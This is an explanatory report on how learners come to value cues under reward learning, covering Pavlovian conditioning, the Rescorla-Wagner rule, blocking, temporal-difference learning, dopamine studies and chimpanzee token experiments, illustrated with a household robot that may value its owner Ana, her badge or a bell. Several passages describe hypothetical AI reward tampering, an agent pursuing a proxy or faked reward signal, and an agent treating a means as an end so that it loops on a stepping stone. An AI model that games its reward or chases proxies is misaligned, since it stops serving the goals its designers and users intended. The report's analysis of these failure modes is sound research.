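# Which objects become valued when an agent learns from built-in rewards

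## What does it mean to come to value something?

In reward learning, an animal or a machine changes what it does according to how well things turn out for it. Every such learner starts with some events that it is built to treat as good, such as sugar on the tongue for a hungry rat or an increase in score for a game-playing program. These events are *primary rewards*, and the learner needs no experience to respond to them. But most of what a grown animal pursues is not a primary reward. People work for money, and a dog runs to the door at the jingle of a lead. At some point the learner began to treat these things as worth having, and the question is why it did so with them and not with the many other things that were around at the same moments.

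Experiments on how animals come to value things go back to Ivan Pavlov, a Russian physiologist who gave dogs food after the sound of a metronome. After enough repetitions, the dogs salivated at the sound alone. The sound had become a *cue*, meaning anything the learner can perceive that comes to predict a primary reward (psychologists say "conditioned stimulus"). This is called classical, or Pavlovian, conditioning, and in it the food arrives whatever the dog does. In instrumental conditioning, the food depends on what the animal does. For example, a rat presses a lever, receives a pellet, and then presses more often. Outside the laboratory the two usually occur together, since a rat that presses a lever also sees the lever, and the sight of it predicts the pellet. Sometimes an animal will learn a new action just to produce a cue. Psychologists then call the cue a *secondary reinforcer*,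 and money is the usual human example.

### Drives and reward functions

*“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* (2022) starts from the premise that nothing in the environment, not even food or water, is good or bad in itself, so the animal has to do the evaluating, using internal machinery that evolution presumably shaped. Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, guesses that genes specify about a hundred primary reinforcers. Sweetness rewards an animal that is short of energy, salt rewards one that is short of salt, and a bitter taste, which may mean poison, punishes.

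Built-in rewards need not cover everything the body requires. An animal that lacks a particular vitamin probably has no inborn taste for it. According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), the animal instead seems to learn to prefer the flavour of a food that contains the vitamin, because its condition improves some time after it eats that food. A craving that looks innate may therefore be learned.

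In a computer program, a reward function does the same job. It is a piece of code that takes in information about the situation and outputs a number. Training then makes behaviour that led to high numbers more likely. The parallel with bodily drives is close enough to formalize. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (2014), Keramati and Gutkin represent the state of the body as a point in a space with one dimension for each quantity the body regulates. They define primary reward as an outcome's approximate ability to bring that point back to its balance. In the simplest version, let *d* be the distance from the balance point. The reward for a step is then *d* before the step minus *d* after it. A glass of water therefore gives a positive reward when the animal is thirsty, but a zero or negative reward once the thirst has gone.

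The parallel between programs and brains is limited because a program usually has one reward number, while a brain probably has many systems that each assess part of what is going on, with no single master signal.

### Ana and the charger

Suppose a household robot's only built-in reward is having its battery charged. Every evening Ana, who wears a red badge, rings a bell and then plugs in the charger. After a few weeks, the robot rolls into the hall when the bell rings, follows Ana around and waits beside the socket.

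The robot might have come to value Ana, or it might equally have come to value the badge, the bell, the charger, or the reward signal that its circuits produce when current flows. On an ordinary evening all of these occur together, so the robot would behave the same way whichever one it valued. Someone could watch it for a year without finding out whether it cared about Ana. If Ana is what the designers intended the robot to value, the badge is a *proxy*, because it accompanied the intended goal throughout training and the robot can pursue it in the goal's place.

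Used loosely, "reward" can refer to several different parts of this story. Ana and the charger are objects in the world. The reward signal is a number produced inside the robot by its reward function when the meter registers current. The robot also has a *learned value* for each situation, which is its estimate of how much reward lies ahead. That estimate rises sharply when the bell rings, before the battery has received any charge. The design fixes the rewards, but the robot learns the values from experience and revises them whenever the reward it receives differs from the reward it expected (a difference known as the *prediction error*). The robot bases its choices on these values. It goes to the hall because the hall has a high learned value, even though standing there doesn't charge the battery.

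The reward signal can also become separated from the object, because a reward function receives only information about the world. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent whose task concerns the position of a diamond and whose reward depends on its beliefs about that position. Such a reward encourages the real task only while those beliefs match real progress. In the robot's case, a loose wire could make the meter read "charging" all day, so the signal would continue while the battery ran flat.

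Animals will pursue a signal of this sort even when no rewarding object accompanies it. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (2013), mice pressed a lever for laser light that directly activated their dopamine neurons, though pressing brought no food or water. Bursts of activity in these neurons help drive reward learning.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a way to distinguish an agent that values the reward signal from one that values the thing being rewarded. It defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that collects a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. Turner's example is a choice between reward without pizza and pizza without reward. For the robot, the choice would be between a faked meter reading and a real charge with the meter disconnected. The definition depends only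 on the agent's choices, so an agent can satisfy it without explicitly representing reward.

### Four tests of valuing

Researchers infer what a rat values from its behavior. In *Quantifying Individual Variation in the Propensity to Attribute Incentive Salience*, Meyer, Lovic and colleagues (2012) give three signs that an animal wants a cue rather than merely being informed by it. The animal approaches the cue and will work to get it, and the cue spurs the animal to seek the reward. Psychologists call this attractiveness *incentive salience*. This report also uses a fourth sign, which is that the animal keeps pursuing the object after it stops bringing reward.

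Approach is the easiest to measure. In experiments with rats, a lever slides into the cage for eight seconds, slides out again, and a pellet drops into a cup whether or not the rat has touched anything. The experimenters record how often the rat handles the lever, on what share of trials, and how soon, and they do the same for the cup. Animals that have learned the same connection can differ a good deal in what they approach. In the 1930s Zener rang a bell before feeding unrestrained dogs. Some moved towards the bell and then backed up to eat, while others glanced at the bell and fixed their eyes on the food pan.

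To find out whether an animal will work for a cue, the experimenter removes the food and offers the cue as the only reward. In *The Form of a Conditioned Stimulus*, Meyer, Cogan and Robinson (2014) removed the food cup and gave rats two holes to poke their noses into. Poking one hole played, for three seconds, a tone that had previously come before food, while poking the other did nothing. Rats that poke the first hole more often than the second are working for the tone itself.

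*The three principles of action* (2013) describes the three stages needed to show the energising effect. In its example, a rat first learns that a sound precedes food. Separately, with no sound playing, it learns to press a lever for food. Then the experimenter plays the sound while the lever is available, and the rat presses more than it does in silence, although nobody paired the sound with pressing. This is called *Pavlovian-instrumental transfer*.

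Experimenters can test persistence in two ways. They can stop delivering the reward, or they can make it less desirable, for instance by letting the animal eat its fill beforehand, which is called *devaluation*. *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning* (2018) reviews experiments that used both. Rats that had eaten their fill visited the food well less often but handled the lever as much as before. When the food stopped coming, lever-pressing in the rats that favoured the lever declined less than food-well visits did in the rats that favoured the well.

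The same tests apply to the robot. It values the bell in every testable sense if it rolls towards the bell, learns to push a button that rings it, speeds up at a separately learned chore while the bell is ringing, and still seeks out the bell when its battery is full or long after the charger has broken.

In real cases the tests can disagree, as they did with the tone. Rats can tell where a sound comes from but do not readily walk up to it, and during training with the tone all of them went to the food cup. Yet they poked their noses to hear it, and those that had earlier approached a lever worked no harder for the tone than those that had not. A researcher who had measured only approach would have concluded that the rats did not value the tone. Part of the reason they did not approach it has little to do with wanting, since a rat can sniff and bite a lever but can do nothing with a tone.

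Persistence alone doesn't show that an animal values an object. A rat that keeps handling the lever after eating its fill may want the lever for its own sake, or it may be acting from habit, with the sight of the lever triggering the movement without any expectation of food. The results in *The Nature of Phenotypic Variation in Pavlovian Conditioning* fit that kind of habit rather well. It is therefore safer to state which tests an object has passed than to say that an animal values it.

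### Means and ends

Even if the robot passes all four tests for the bell, it may want the bell only because it leads to a charge, or it may want the bell for its own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this difference with Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices. When Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, the assistant can't tell from that choice alone whether she likes vegetables better or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the second case, the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

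The distinction between ends and means corresponds to the one between reward and learned value. An end is a situation that is rewarding in itself, while a means may have no reward, or even negative reward, and still have a high value because of what it leads to. People and animals consider what comes next when they choose, so their choices reflect both reward and learned value. Marklund and colleagues prove that this can badly mislead an observer. A common method of inferring someone's goals assumes that, of two short stretches of behaviour, the person picks the one that contains more reward. If the person is also looking ahead, and each stretch is a single step, then with enough data the method's estimate of reward is exactly the person's value function, up to a constant. The observer would then mistake every useful means for an end. With longer stretches, the estimate is a mixture of reward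 and value.

Engineers often give an agent some credit for reaching milestones, which speeds up learning because the agent then heads for them. Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how such credit can do harm. In the *common* state nothing happens, and an agent that tries to leave has only a small probability of succeeding at each step. Leaving takes it to the *instrumental* state, where it gets a reward of -1 per step and can stay indefinitely. From there it can move to the *terminal* state, which gives a large reward once and sends it back to the beginning.

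Suppose the prize is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1 in 100 per step. A full round then takes about 102 steps and nets 99, or 0.97 per step, which is the best possible result. Now suppose the agent mistakenly scores the instrumental state at +5, a twentieth of the prize. By its own estimate, continuing the rounds earns about 1.03 per step (105 in 102 steps), while staying in the instrumental state earns 5 per step. It therefore stays there forever and actually earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

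The general theorem applies to any scoring that mixes true reward *r* with value *V* in the proportion (1 − β)*r* + β*V*. Even when β is small, the same collapse occurs if the prize is large enough and the chance of leaving is small enough, as long as β stays above some fixed minimum. The proof covers only this toy world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the real prize is hard to revisit and a low-reward stepping stone is easy to revisit. Elsewhere, the confusion could well be harmless. Ana's robot might be in the bad case if it could ring the bell at any time. If the bell had a modest score of its own, the robot may do best, by its own scoring, to ring it all night on a dying battery.

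Training seldom reveals whether an agent wants something as a means or for its own sake, because in training the means keeps leading to the end. If one robot wants the bell for the charge and another wants the bell for its own sake, both go to the same place at the same time and collect the same reward, so the reward favours neither. Telling them apart requires a *distinguishing case*, a situation in which the two objects no longer occur together: the bell rings and no charge follows, or Ana comes home without her badge and a neighbour is wearing it.

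Even then, the answer may not be clear right away, because an agent that wants the bell only as a means will keep answering it until it has learned that the bell no longer brings the reward. The mice with the laser gave an unusually clear result. When pressing the lever stopped producing stimulation, they cut back at once, whereas mice that had been pressing for food cut back gradually. The experimenters then reversed the arrangement, so that stimulation came every 10 seconds if a mouse left the lever alone, and each press delayed it by 15 seconds. Over three sessions, all of the mice came to press less. They had wanted the stimulation and had pressed the lever only to get it. While every press still brought a pulse of light, a fondness for the lever would have explained their pressing just as well.

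## When several cues predict a reward, which one gains value?

Ana and her badge come into the hall together every evening, and a charge follows. The robot has to divide the credit between them. Engineers call this *credit assignment*, the process that determines which of the preceding cues, thoughts or actions a reward strengthens. Experiments in the late 1960s showed that a cue doesn't always gain value when it occurs with a reward. Its gain also depends on which other cues are present and on what the animal has already learned about them. Ana and the badge may therefore gain different amounts of value, even though they arrive together.

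### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put this into an equation that is still the usual starting point. After each trial, the value of every cue *i* that was present changes by

Δ*V*ᵢ = αᵢ × β × (λ − Σ*V*)

*V*ᵢ is the learned value of the cue, and Δ*V*ᵢ is the change in it. αᵢ is the cue's salience, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how noticeable it is. β is a learning rate that depends on the reward. λ is the most value the reward can support, and is zero on a trial without a reward. Σ*V* is the sum of the values of all the cues present, so the term in brackets is the prediction error. The cues compete because this one error updates all their values, so the more of the reward one cue already predicts, the less value the others can gain.

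Suppose that the badge has a salience of 0.3 because it is bright red, that Ana has a salience of 0.1, and that β and λ are both 1. On the first evening nothing predicts the charge, so the error is 1, and the badge gains 0.3 and Ana gains 0.1. On the second evening they jointly predict 0.4, so the error is 0.6, and they gain 0.18 and 0.06. The badge always gains three times as much as Ana, and learning stops when the two values add up to 1, so the badge ends with 0.75 and Ana with 0.25. The rule has no term for the fact that Ana plugged in the cable every time.

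Ana can gain even less value if the badge starts predicting the reward before she arrives. Suppose the badge hung on the charger for months before Ana moved in, and its value had already reached 1. When she starts wearing it, the error is zero from the first evening on, so she gains no value. If the badge had only reached 0.6, the two would split the remaining 0.4 three to one, with 0.3 going to the badge and 0.1 to Ana.

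Ana can overtake the badge if the badge sometimes appears without her. Suppose evenings when Ana wears the badge and charges the robot alternate with evenings when someone else wears it and no charge comes. On the evenings without Ana, the badge predicts a reward that doesn't arrive, so the error is negative and the badge loses value. After four pairs of evenings, the badge's value is about 0.32 and Ana's is 0.27. After eight pairs, the values are 0.27 and 0.42, and after thirty they are 0.08 and 0.83. Eventually Ana has all of the value. The same thing happens if Ana sometimes charges the robot without wearing the badge. Salience therefore determines the final division of value only if Ana and the badge always appear together; otherwise, it affects how long the robot takes to learn which one predicts the charge.

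### Overshadowing and blocking

When Pavlov presented a strong and a weak stimulus together before food, the weak one later produced no response on its own, although dogs could learn about it perfectly well when it was the only cue. This is called *overshadowing*. Kamin (1967) pointed out in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning* that some of Pavlov's dogs had already been trained with the stronger stimulus, so he repeated the experiment with inexperienced rats.

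Kamin's rats pressed a bar for food. Occasionally a light, a noise, or both came on for three minutes and ended with a brief shock. A rat that has learned to fear the cue presses less while it is on. Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by that number plus the presses in the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue made no difference, and a ratio near zero means the rat almost stopped pressing. After eight trials with a light and a faint 50-decibel noise together, the ratio was 0.03 for the light and 0.42 for the noise. After sixteen trials with the light and an 80-decibel noise, the rats had learned about both, though more about the light (0.05 for the light and 0.25 for the noise).

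These are experiments on fear, and rats avoid cues for shock. But Kamin mentions that H. M. Jenkins, in the same laboratory, got very similar results with pigeons working for food.

Overshadowing disappeared when Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes. Rats then almost completely stopped pressing in response to the faint noise as well as the light. A stronger shock means a larger λ in the equation, so even a cue with a small share of it may stop a rat pressing. An observer who saw the rats react fully to both cues could not infer that the cues had equal value.

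The more famous result is *blocking*, where an earlier cue keeps a later one from gaining value. Kamin gave one group of rats sixteen trials of noise and shock, then eight trials in which a light came on with the noise before the shock. When he then tested the light alone, the ratio was 0.45, almost the same as in rats that had never had the light before a shock (0.44). In rats that had only the eight trials with both cues, it was 0.05. Only these rats feared the light, although the first group had also seen it come before a shock eight times.

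The rats had noticed the light, though Kamin at first thought they hadn't. On the first trial with the added light, before that trial's shock could have taught them anything, 106 of 153 rats pressed more than on the previous trial, and only 17 pressed less. They learned a little about the light on that trial and nothing measurable on later ones, apparently because the change made the shock slightly unexpected only once. When Kamin raised the shock to 4 milliamperes as he added the light, the rats did learn to fear the light (0.14), whereas rats that had the strong shock from the start mostly did not (0.36). He concluded that an animal learns about a cue only if the outcome surprises it. He speculated that a surprise makes the animal scan back over what has just happened. Recent work on dopamine has returned to this idea.

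### Fifteen failures to find blocking

Blocking became the standard test for theories of learning, but it is harder to produce than its fame suggests. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues) reports fifteen experiments with mice and rats, using shock or food, none of which produced a significant blocking effect. The last was a pre-registered replication of a published experiment, with 60 rats. For fifteen days, half of the rats heard one sound before food, and the other half heard a different sound before food. Then, for five days, all of them received food after the first group's sound and a light were presented together. The light should have gained less value for the first group, which had already learned that the sound predicted food, but both groups responded to the light alike. Pooling all fifteen experiments gave a Bayes factor of 0.13, meaning the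 data were nearly eight times as likely if there was no blocking effect as if there was one.

Soto, in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that most of these failures were to be expected. In ten of the experiments, the cues that should have competed were both sounds. In newer theories, similar cues can merge into a single combined cue, or what an animal learns about one can carry over to the other, and either would weaken blocking. In three more experiments, including the replication with 60 rats, the comparison group hardly responded to the added cue, so there was no learning to block. That leaves two failures, both in mice. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, adds that Kamin used only the first test trial, whereas Maes and colleagues averaged over several unrewarded trials, during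 which the groups would tend to converge.

These objections explain a good deal, although Soto acknowledges that nobody, as far as he knows, had directly tested whether blocking is weaker between cues of the same sense, as he predicts. Maes and colleagues stood by their results in their reply, *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*. Seraganian, who sides with Soto, cites an experiment in which visual cues blocked other visual cues in pigeons just as sounds did.

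Other laboratories find blocking, sometimes under narrow conditions. *The effect of the amount of blocking cue training on blocking* (2016) reports it in mice, but only when training with a visual cue continued well after the animals' response to it had levelled off. *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* (2023) reports an experiment in which 200 people gave blocked cues an average allergy rating of 0.55, slightly below the 0.61 they gave comparison cues.

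So blocking is real, but it isn't reliable enough to count on in any particular case. Whether the badge or Ana came first, the robot may still come to value the other to some degree. If the theories Soto describes are right, the robot might not even treat a badge it only ever sees pinned to Ana's coat as a separate cue.

### Rewards that come without the cue

In blocking, how much value a new cue can gain depends on the animal's history with another cue. It also matters how often the outcome occurs without the cue, as Rescorla (1968) showed in *Probability of Shock in the Presence and Absence of CS*. He gave rats twelve two-minute tones in each of five sessions. One group received shocks only during the tones. A second group received shocks at the same rate during the tones and the rest of the time. When the rats later heard the tone while pressing for food, the first group stopped pressing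 and the second group continued.

Rescorla then varied the probabilities of shock with and without the tone in ten groups of rats. Whenever the two were equal, the rats showed little or no fear of the tone. Rats with a 10 per cent chance of shock in each two-minute tone, and none otherwise, feared the tone considerably more than rats with a 40 per cent chance at all times, even though the first group had received far fewer shocks during it. Fear of the tone depended on the difference between the two probabilities, which psychologists call *contingency*.

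The Rescorla-Wagner rule accounts for this if the box itself counts as a cue. The box is always present, so it gains value from shocks outside the tone and keeps that value during the tone. If the chance of shock is 40 per cent whether or not the tone is on, the box comes to predict all of it and the tone gains nothing, as in blocking. If the chance is 40 per cent during the tone and 10 per cent otherwise, the box settles at 0.1 and the tone gets the remaining 0.3 (with the same learning rate for shock and no shock). Similarly, if the robot's charger switched itself on as often when Ana was out as when she was in, the robot would come to value the house and not Ana, even if she had been there for many charges.

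### Some cues suit some rewards

A cue's salience depends on the outcome that follows as well as on the cue itself, as Garcia and Koelling (1966) showed in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*. Their rats drank flavoured water from a spout, and each lick also set off a light and a noise. Rats that then received an electric shock learned to avoid the light and noise but not the taste, while rats made ill by a toxin or X-rays learned to avoid the taste but not the light and noise.

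This pattern rules out two explanations. If tastes were just more noticeable than lights, rats should have avoided them more after either punishment, and if illness were just a stronger punishment, it should have worked better with both kinds of cue. But the experiment had no control groups. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes the possibility this left open: shock might make rats jumpy about lights and noises, and illness might make them wary of tastes, without the rats connecting the cue to the punishment. Miller and Domjan found that both effects occur but wear off within hours.

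They then designed an experiment in which neither could explain the result. Each rat had one trial, in which either a flash of light or a sweet taste came before either shock or illness. The next day it received the other punishment, so all of these rats experienced both. Several days later, the rats almost completely avoided the light if shock had followed it, and the taste if illness had followed it. They showed no sign of having learned to associate the light with illness or the taste with shock.

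An animal's design therefore influences which cues can gain value from which rewards, even before it has experienced them together. In the equation, α would have to depend on the pairing of cue and reward, not just on the cue. α may also change with experience. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) compares two theories of how this happens. In one, animals pay more attention to cues that have been reliable, and in the other, to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. The first would give an established badge a further advantage over Ana, and the second would favour new cues.

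### When cues come one after another

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats an evening as a single event, but Ana comes in before she rings the bell, and the bell rings before she brings the charger. To deal with sequences, computer scientists use the *temporal-difference* rule, which updates the value of each moment from the moment after it:

*V*(now) ← *V*(now) + η × [*r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)]

The arrow means that the right side replaces the old value. η is the learning rate, and *r* is the reward received on the way to the next moment. γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The square bracket is again a prediction error, but the learner now compares its expectation with both the reward and a later expectation. A cue can therefore gain value from a later cue, even when no reward directly follows the first one.

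In this example, η = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and a charge is worth 1. The robot starts with no values and updates them in the order events occur.

| After evening | Ana appears | Bell rings | Charger comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| Many | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

On the first evening only the charger gains value, because the charge comes straight after it. On the second evening the bell gains half of 0.9 × 0.50, where 0.50 is the charger's new value. Ana first gains value on the third evening, because the bell has some value by then. In the end all three have high values, with Ana's a little lower because she is further from the charge.

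The prediction error also moves back to earlier events. Once the robot has learned the sequence, it expects both the bell and the charge, so only Ana's arrival surprises it. If she always came at exactly six o'clock, the robot would eventually learn to predict her arrival too, from whatever told it the time.

This rule explains how the robot can come to value something as far from the battery as a person at the door. It doesn't separate Ana from her badge, since they arrive at the same moment. If the robot builds up the value of that moment from the cues it can see, Ana and the badge still divide that value as before. The rule also doesn't distinguish the person who causes the charge from a bell that rings beforehand without causing it, and the bell ends up with more value than Ana.

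### Dopamine in place of a reward

In the 1990s, researchers recording from dopamine neurons in monkeys noticed that the neurons' activity was much like the temporal-difference error. The neurons fire in a burst when an unexpected reward arrives. After training, they fire at the cue instead, and their activity dips if the expected reward doesn't come. If these bursts are the teaching signal, producing them artificially after a cue should give the cue value even if the animal gets nothing else.

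In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) presented rats with a cue and briefly activated their dopamine neurons with laser light, without giving them any food or drink. The cue came to trigger dopamine activity and movement by itself. How the rats responded to the cue depended on which neurons the laser had activated. If the neurons were in the ventral tegmental area, the rats went up to the cue and would work to obtain it. If they were in the neighbouring substantia nigra, the cue made the rats move vigorously but did not attract them.

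A bare reinforcement signal can therefore be enough to make an animal want a cue, judged by whether it approaches the cue and works for it, two of the tests described earlier. The cue had only ever come before the signal, never before anything good for the rat. The lever-pressing mice worked for the signal itself, whereas these rats show that the signal can pass its value on to an arbitrary object. It is too simple to speak of a single signal, though, because the two groups of neurons taught the rats different things about similar cues.

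### Does dopamine look forward or back?

The stimulation experiment cannot settle what the dopamine burst signals to the rest of the brain, because the prediction-error account and its main rival both predict that the cue will gain value. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed the rival in 2022. On their account, dopamine marks an event as meaningful and causes the animal to learn what came before it. The animal mainly looks back from rewards and stores what share of them came after the cue. On the prediction-error account, it looks forward from the cue and stores how much reward to expect.

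The two answers can differ greatly. Suppose Ana walks through the hall ten times a day, charges the robot on one of those walks, and is the only person who ever charges it. The chance that a charge follows Ana is 10 per cent (the forward chance), but the chance that Ana came before a given charge is 100 per cent (the backward chance). *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) explains how the learner uses Bayes' rule to get the forward chance from the backward one. The learner multiplies the backward chance by the overall rate of rewards and divides by the rate at which the cue appears, which gives 100% × 1/10, or 10 per cent. The robot acts on this forward estimate, so on an ordinary day it may behave as the other theory predicts.

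The forward and backward estimates behave differently when rewards stop. If Ana stops charging the robot, the rate of charges falls to zero, the forward estimate falls with it, and the robot ignores her. But the backward estimate stays at 100 per cent, because only a charge can change it. That would explain why animals that have stopped responding to a cue often start again within a few trials once the reward returns, which the plain Rescorla-Wagner rule doesn't explain. Defenders of prediction error usually account for this by adding hidden contexts. On this account, the animal decides that it is in a new situation, learns that the cue doesn't predict reward there, and keeps the old value for when the old situation returns.

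Jeong and colleagues tested this with mice that had learned to lick for sugar water after either of two tones, A and B. For one group, they played tone A without sugar until the mice stopped licking. For another, they did the same but mixed in trials in which tone B was still sometimes followed by sugar. They then stopped rewarding tone B as well, and finally paired both tones with sugar again. The first group licked for tone A again within a few trials. The second group took about as long as it had the first time, and 40 per cent of its mice never started again. Sugar delivered without tone A had apparently erased their memory of tone A. When the experimenters silenced the dopamine neurons for five seconds after each of those rewards, the memory survived.

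The results from another group of mice are harder to explain with the hidden-context theories. These mice had five days of tone A without sugar before any days of tone B with sugar. According to the theories, by the time tone B began, the mice should have stored the old value of tone A where later training wouldn't change it. They should then have relearned that value quickly, but they relearned it slowly.

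*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026) found that animals learn from each reward in proportion to the time between rewards, so the total training time needed stayed the same across a twentyfold range in the number of experiences. If that held for the robot, one that Ana charged once a day would come to value her in about as many days as one that she charged ten times a day. This result follows naturally from the backward-looking account. Standard temporal-difference models don't predict it, though one could add a learning rate that grows with the interval between rewards.

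Qian and colleagues, however, found that unannounced rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue more than rewards that follow some other cue. If a learner only counts how many rewards the first cue preceded, its response should weaken equally in both cases, so they took this as evidence for forward-looking learning. Jeong and colleagues answer that animals partly generalise between cues for the same reward, which preserves the response to the first cue as long as every reward follows some cue. Their own mice showed signs of this. But neither theory originally included generalisation, and a theory loses some of its advantage when it needs an extra assumption to explain a contrary result.

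The two-tone experiments are strong evidence that rewards received without a cue can weaken what an animal has learned about that cue. They are weaker evidence against prediction errors in general, because the researchers who favour the backward-looking account also chose and simulated the rival models. These researchers concede that one rival model, which correctly predicted the results of the first two groups, may have failed on the dopamine experiment because of how it was programmed.

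The theories disagree about what happens to the robot's attachment to Ana while she is away. Suppose she stops charging the robot, it loses interest in her, and a neighbour then charges it for a month in her absence. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, the neighbour's charges can't affect Ana's value, because only cues that are present change in value. Under the hidden-context theories, the robot's old attachment to her would remain intact. Under the backward-looking account, each charge from the neighbour weakens that attachment, so the robot would have to learn Ana's value from scratch when she starts charging it again.

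## When does a signal of reward become rewarding in itself?

The robot can learn that the bell predicts a charge without valuing the bell itself. If it does value the sound, it should work to hear it even when no charge follows. Psychologists identify secondary reinforcers in a similar way, by testing whether animals will work for a signal alone.

### Working for the cue alone

Meyer and colleagues tested whether a signal had become rewarding by letting rats poke their noses into a hole to hear a tone that had previously come before food. Other experimenters use levers. *The amygdala* defines the procedure as one that uses an action new to the animal. A rat that pressed a lever for food last week may keep pressing it out of habit, whatever the lever now produces.

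Rats will press a lever for lights and sounds that have never signalled anything, so comparing a lever that produces a reward cue with one that does nothing can't fully show that the cue has become rewarding. *Conditioned reinforcement can be mediated by either outcome-specific or general affective representations* (Burke, Franz and colleagues, 2007) therefore gave the second lever a cue of its own. One lever produced a one-second cue that had come before flavoured sugar pellets. The other produced a cue that had never come before food or, for some rats, one that blocking should have kept from gaining value. The rats worked more for the pellet cue, so they weren't just pressing to make something happen. Rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala, a brain region that helps connect cues with rewards, showed no such preference.

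Another control is a second group of animals that receives the cue and the reward at unrelated times. *The attribution of incentive salience to Pavlovian alcohol cues* used this control to test whether rats would poke their noses into a hole to bring out a lever that had earlier come before alcohol. In the first test, neither group appeared to work for the lever. With repeated testing, the rats that had learned to connect the lever with alcohol began to work for it. A single short session can therefore miss a secondary reinforcer.

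With such controls, the effect is much easier to reproduce than blocking. *Sensitivity to food and cocaine cues are independent traits* reports a version of the test on more than 1,500 rats. They poked their noses far more into the hole that produced a lever previously paired with food than into the hole that didn't. The effect was strongest in the rats that had approached the lever most during training.

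An animal can know that a cue leads to food and still not work to get the cue. In *Preconditioned cues have no value*, rats first learned, without food, that cue A came before cue B, and later learned that B came before food. They readily pressed a lever for B, but they pressed for A no more than for a control cue. The temporal-difference rule predicts this because it passes value back from B to A only if A comes before B when B already has value, and these rats had experienced the two together only while B had no value. Similarly, if the robot learned that the slam of Ana's car door comes before the bell, and only later learned that the bell comes before a charge, it might recognise the slam as a sign of a charge and still do nothing to hear it.

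### Chimpanzees and poker chips

Unlike a tone, a token is an object that an animal can keep and spend later. In the 1930s John Wolfe, a psychologist at Yale, taught six young chimpanzees to put white poker chips into a vending machine that delivered one grape per chip. *Payday for Primates* (1947), a popular account of the work in Natural History, reports that the chimpanzees were at first less interested in the chips than in their toys. Once the chips bought grapes, the animals scrambled for the chips and stole them. Brass slugs also fitted the slot but bought nothing, and within days the chimpanzees had learned to leave them on the floor.

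Wolfe then had them work for the chips by lifting a weighted handle. *Evolutionary origins of money categorization and exchange* (De Petrillo, Caroli and colleagues, 2019) reports that three chimpanzees worked about as well for chips as for food, while a fourth did better with food. This doesn't meet the strict test because the chimpanzees had already learned to lift the handle for grapes. John Cowles came closer in 1937. His two chimpanzees quickly learned to pick the correct option from several, whether the reward was food or tokens, though one of them did better overall with food. Much later, chimpanzees learned a new matching task with only tokens as the reward.

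Even so, all of these tokens could buy food afterwards. The experiments show that a chimpanzee will learn and work for something it can't eat yet, but they don't show that it would work for a chip it could never spend. Several of Wolfe's observations suggest that it would not. One chimpanzee, Velt, worked hard when he could spend each chip at once but stopped when he had to wait an hour. Two others, Moos and Bimba, would work for chips they could spend only the next day. Moos seemed to hoard chips in one ten-minute session, lifting an eighteen-pound handle until he had 185, but he worked less when he already had some. He almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times when he started with no chips, but he lifted it 13 times when Wolfe gave him 30 beforehand.

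The chimpanzees also valued different chips according to what they needed. When red chips could be exchanged for water, thirsty animals chose them over the chips for grapes. A yellow chip could be exchanged for a ride back to the home cage. One day Bula was busy exchanging chips for grapes when Wolfe put a white rat on the floor beside her. She edged around it, grabbed a yellow chip, put it in the slot by the door and jumped on his back.

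De Petrillo and colleagues also found that the value of tokens depended on what they could buy, this time in six capuchin monkeys. When the researchers stopped giving food for a token that had bought peanuts in earlier studies, every monkey eventually stopped handing it over. The monkeys then chose among old tokens that still bought food, new tokens that bought food, tokens that no longer bought food, and objects that had never bought anything. They exchanged the old and new working tokens about equally and largely ignored the rest. In a second experiment, they gave up a piece of food for a token that bought a better one, and did so more reliably when the gain was bigger.

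None of this requires an animal to understand that a chip represents food. In *Cumulative Record. Chapter 21*, the psychologist B. F. Skinner recalls that he made this point by training a rat to behave much like the chimpanzees. The Association for Behavior Analysis International's *Token Reinforcement* lists later experiments in which rats pressed levers for marbles and pigeons pecked to light lamps, which they could then exchange for food.

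Timothy Hackenberg reviewed research on token systems in 2009. He divided a token system into three linked rules, which set what an animal must do to earn a token, what it must do before it can exchange its tokens, and what each token can be exchanged for. He treated tokens as secondary reinforcers, but he also thought it mattered that an animal can tell from its growing pile how close it is to an exchange. Animals might work for tokens only because the tokens signal this progress.

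### Rewards or signposts?

On the traditional view, a cue that has come before food strengthens whatever action produced it, just as food would. In a 2010 review, Timothy Shahan explored the alternative that such cues guide an animal to food, as signposts would. A driver who wants to reach Rome will take the road with signs to Rome, and will prefer a road with more of them, without caring about the signs themselves. Likewise, a rat that presses a lever for a tone may be following the tone towards food, in which case the tone would remain only a means to the food.

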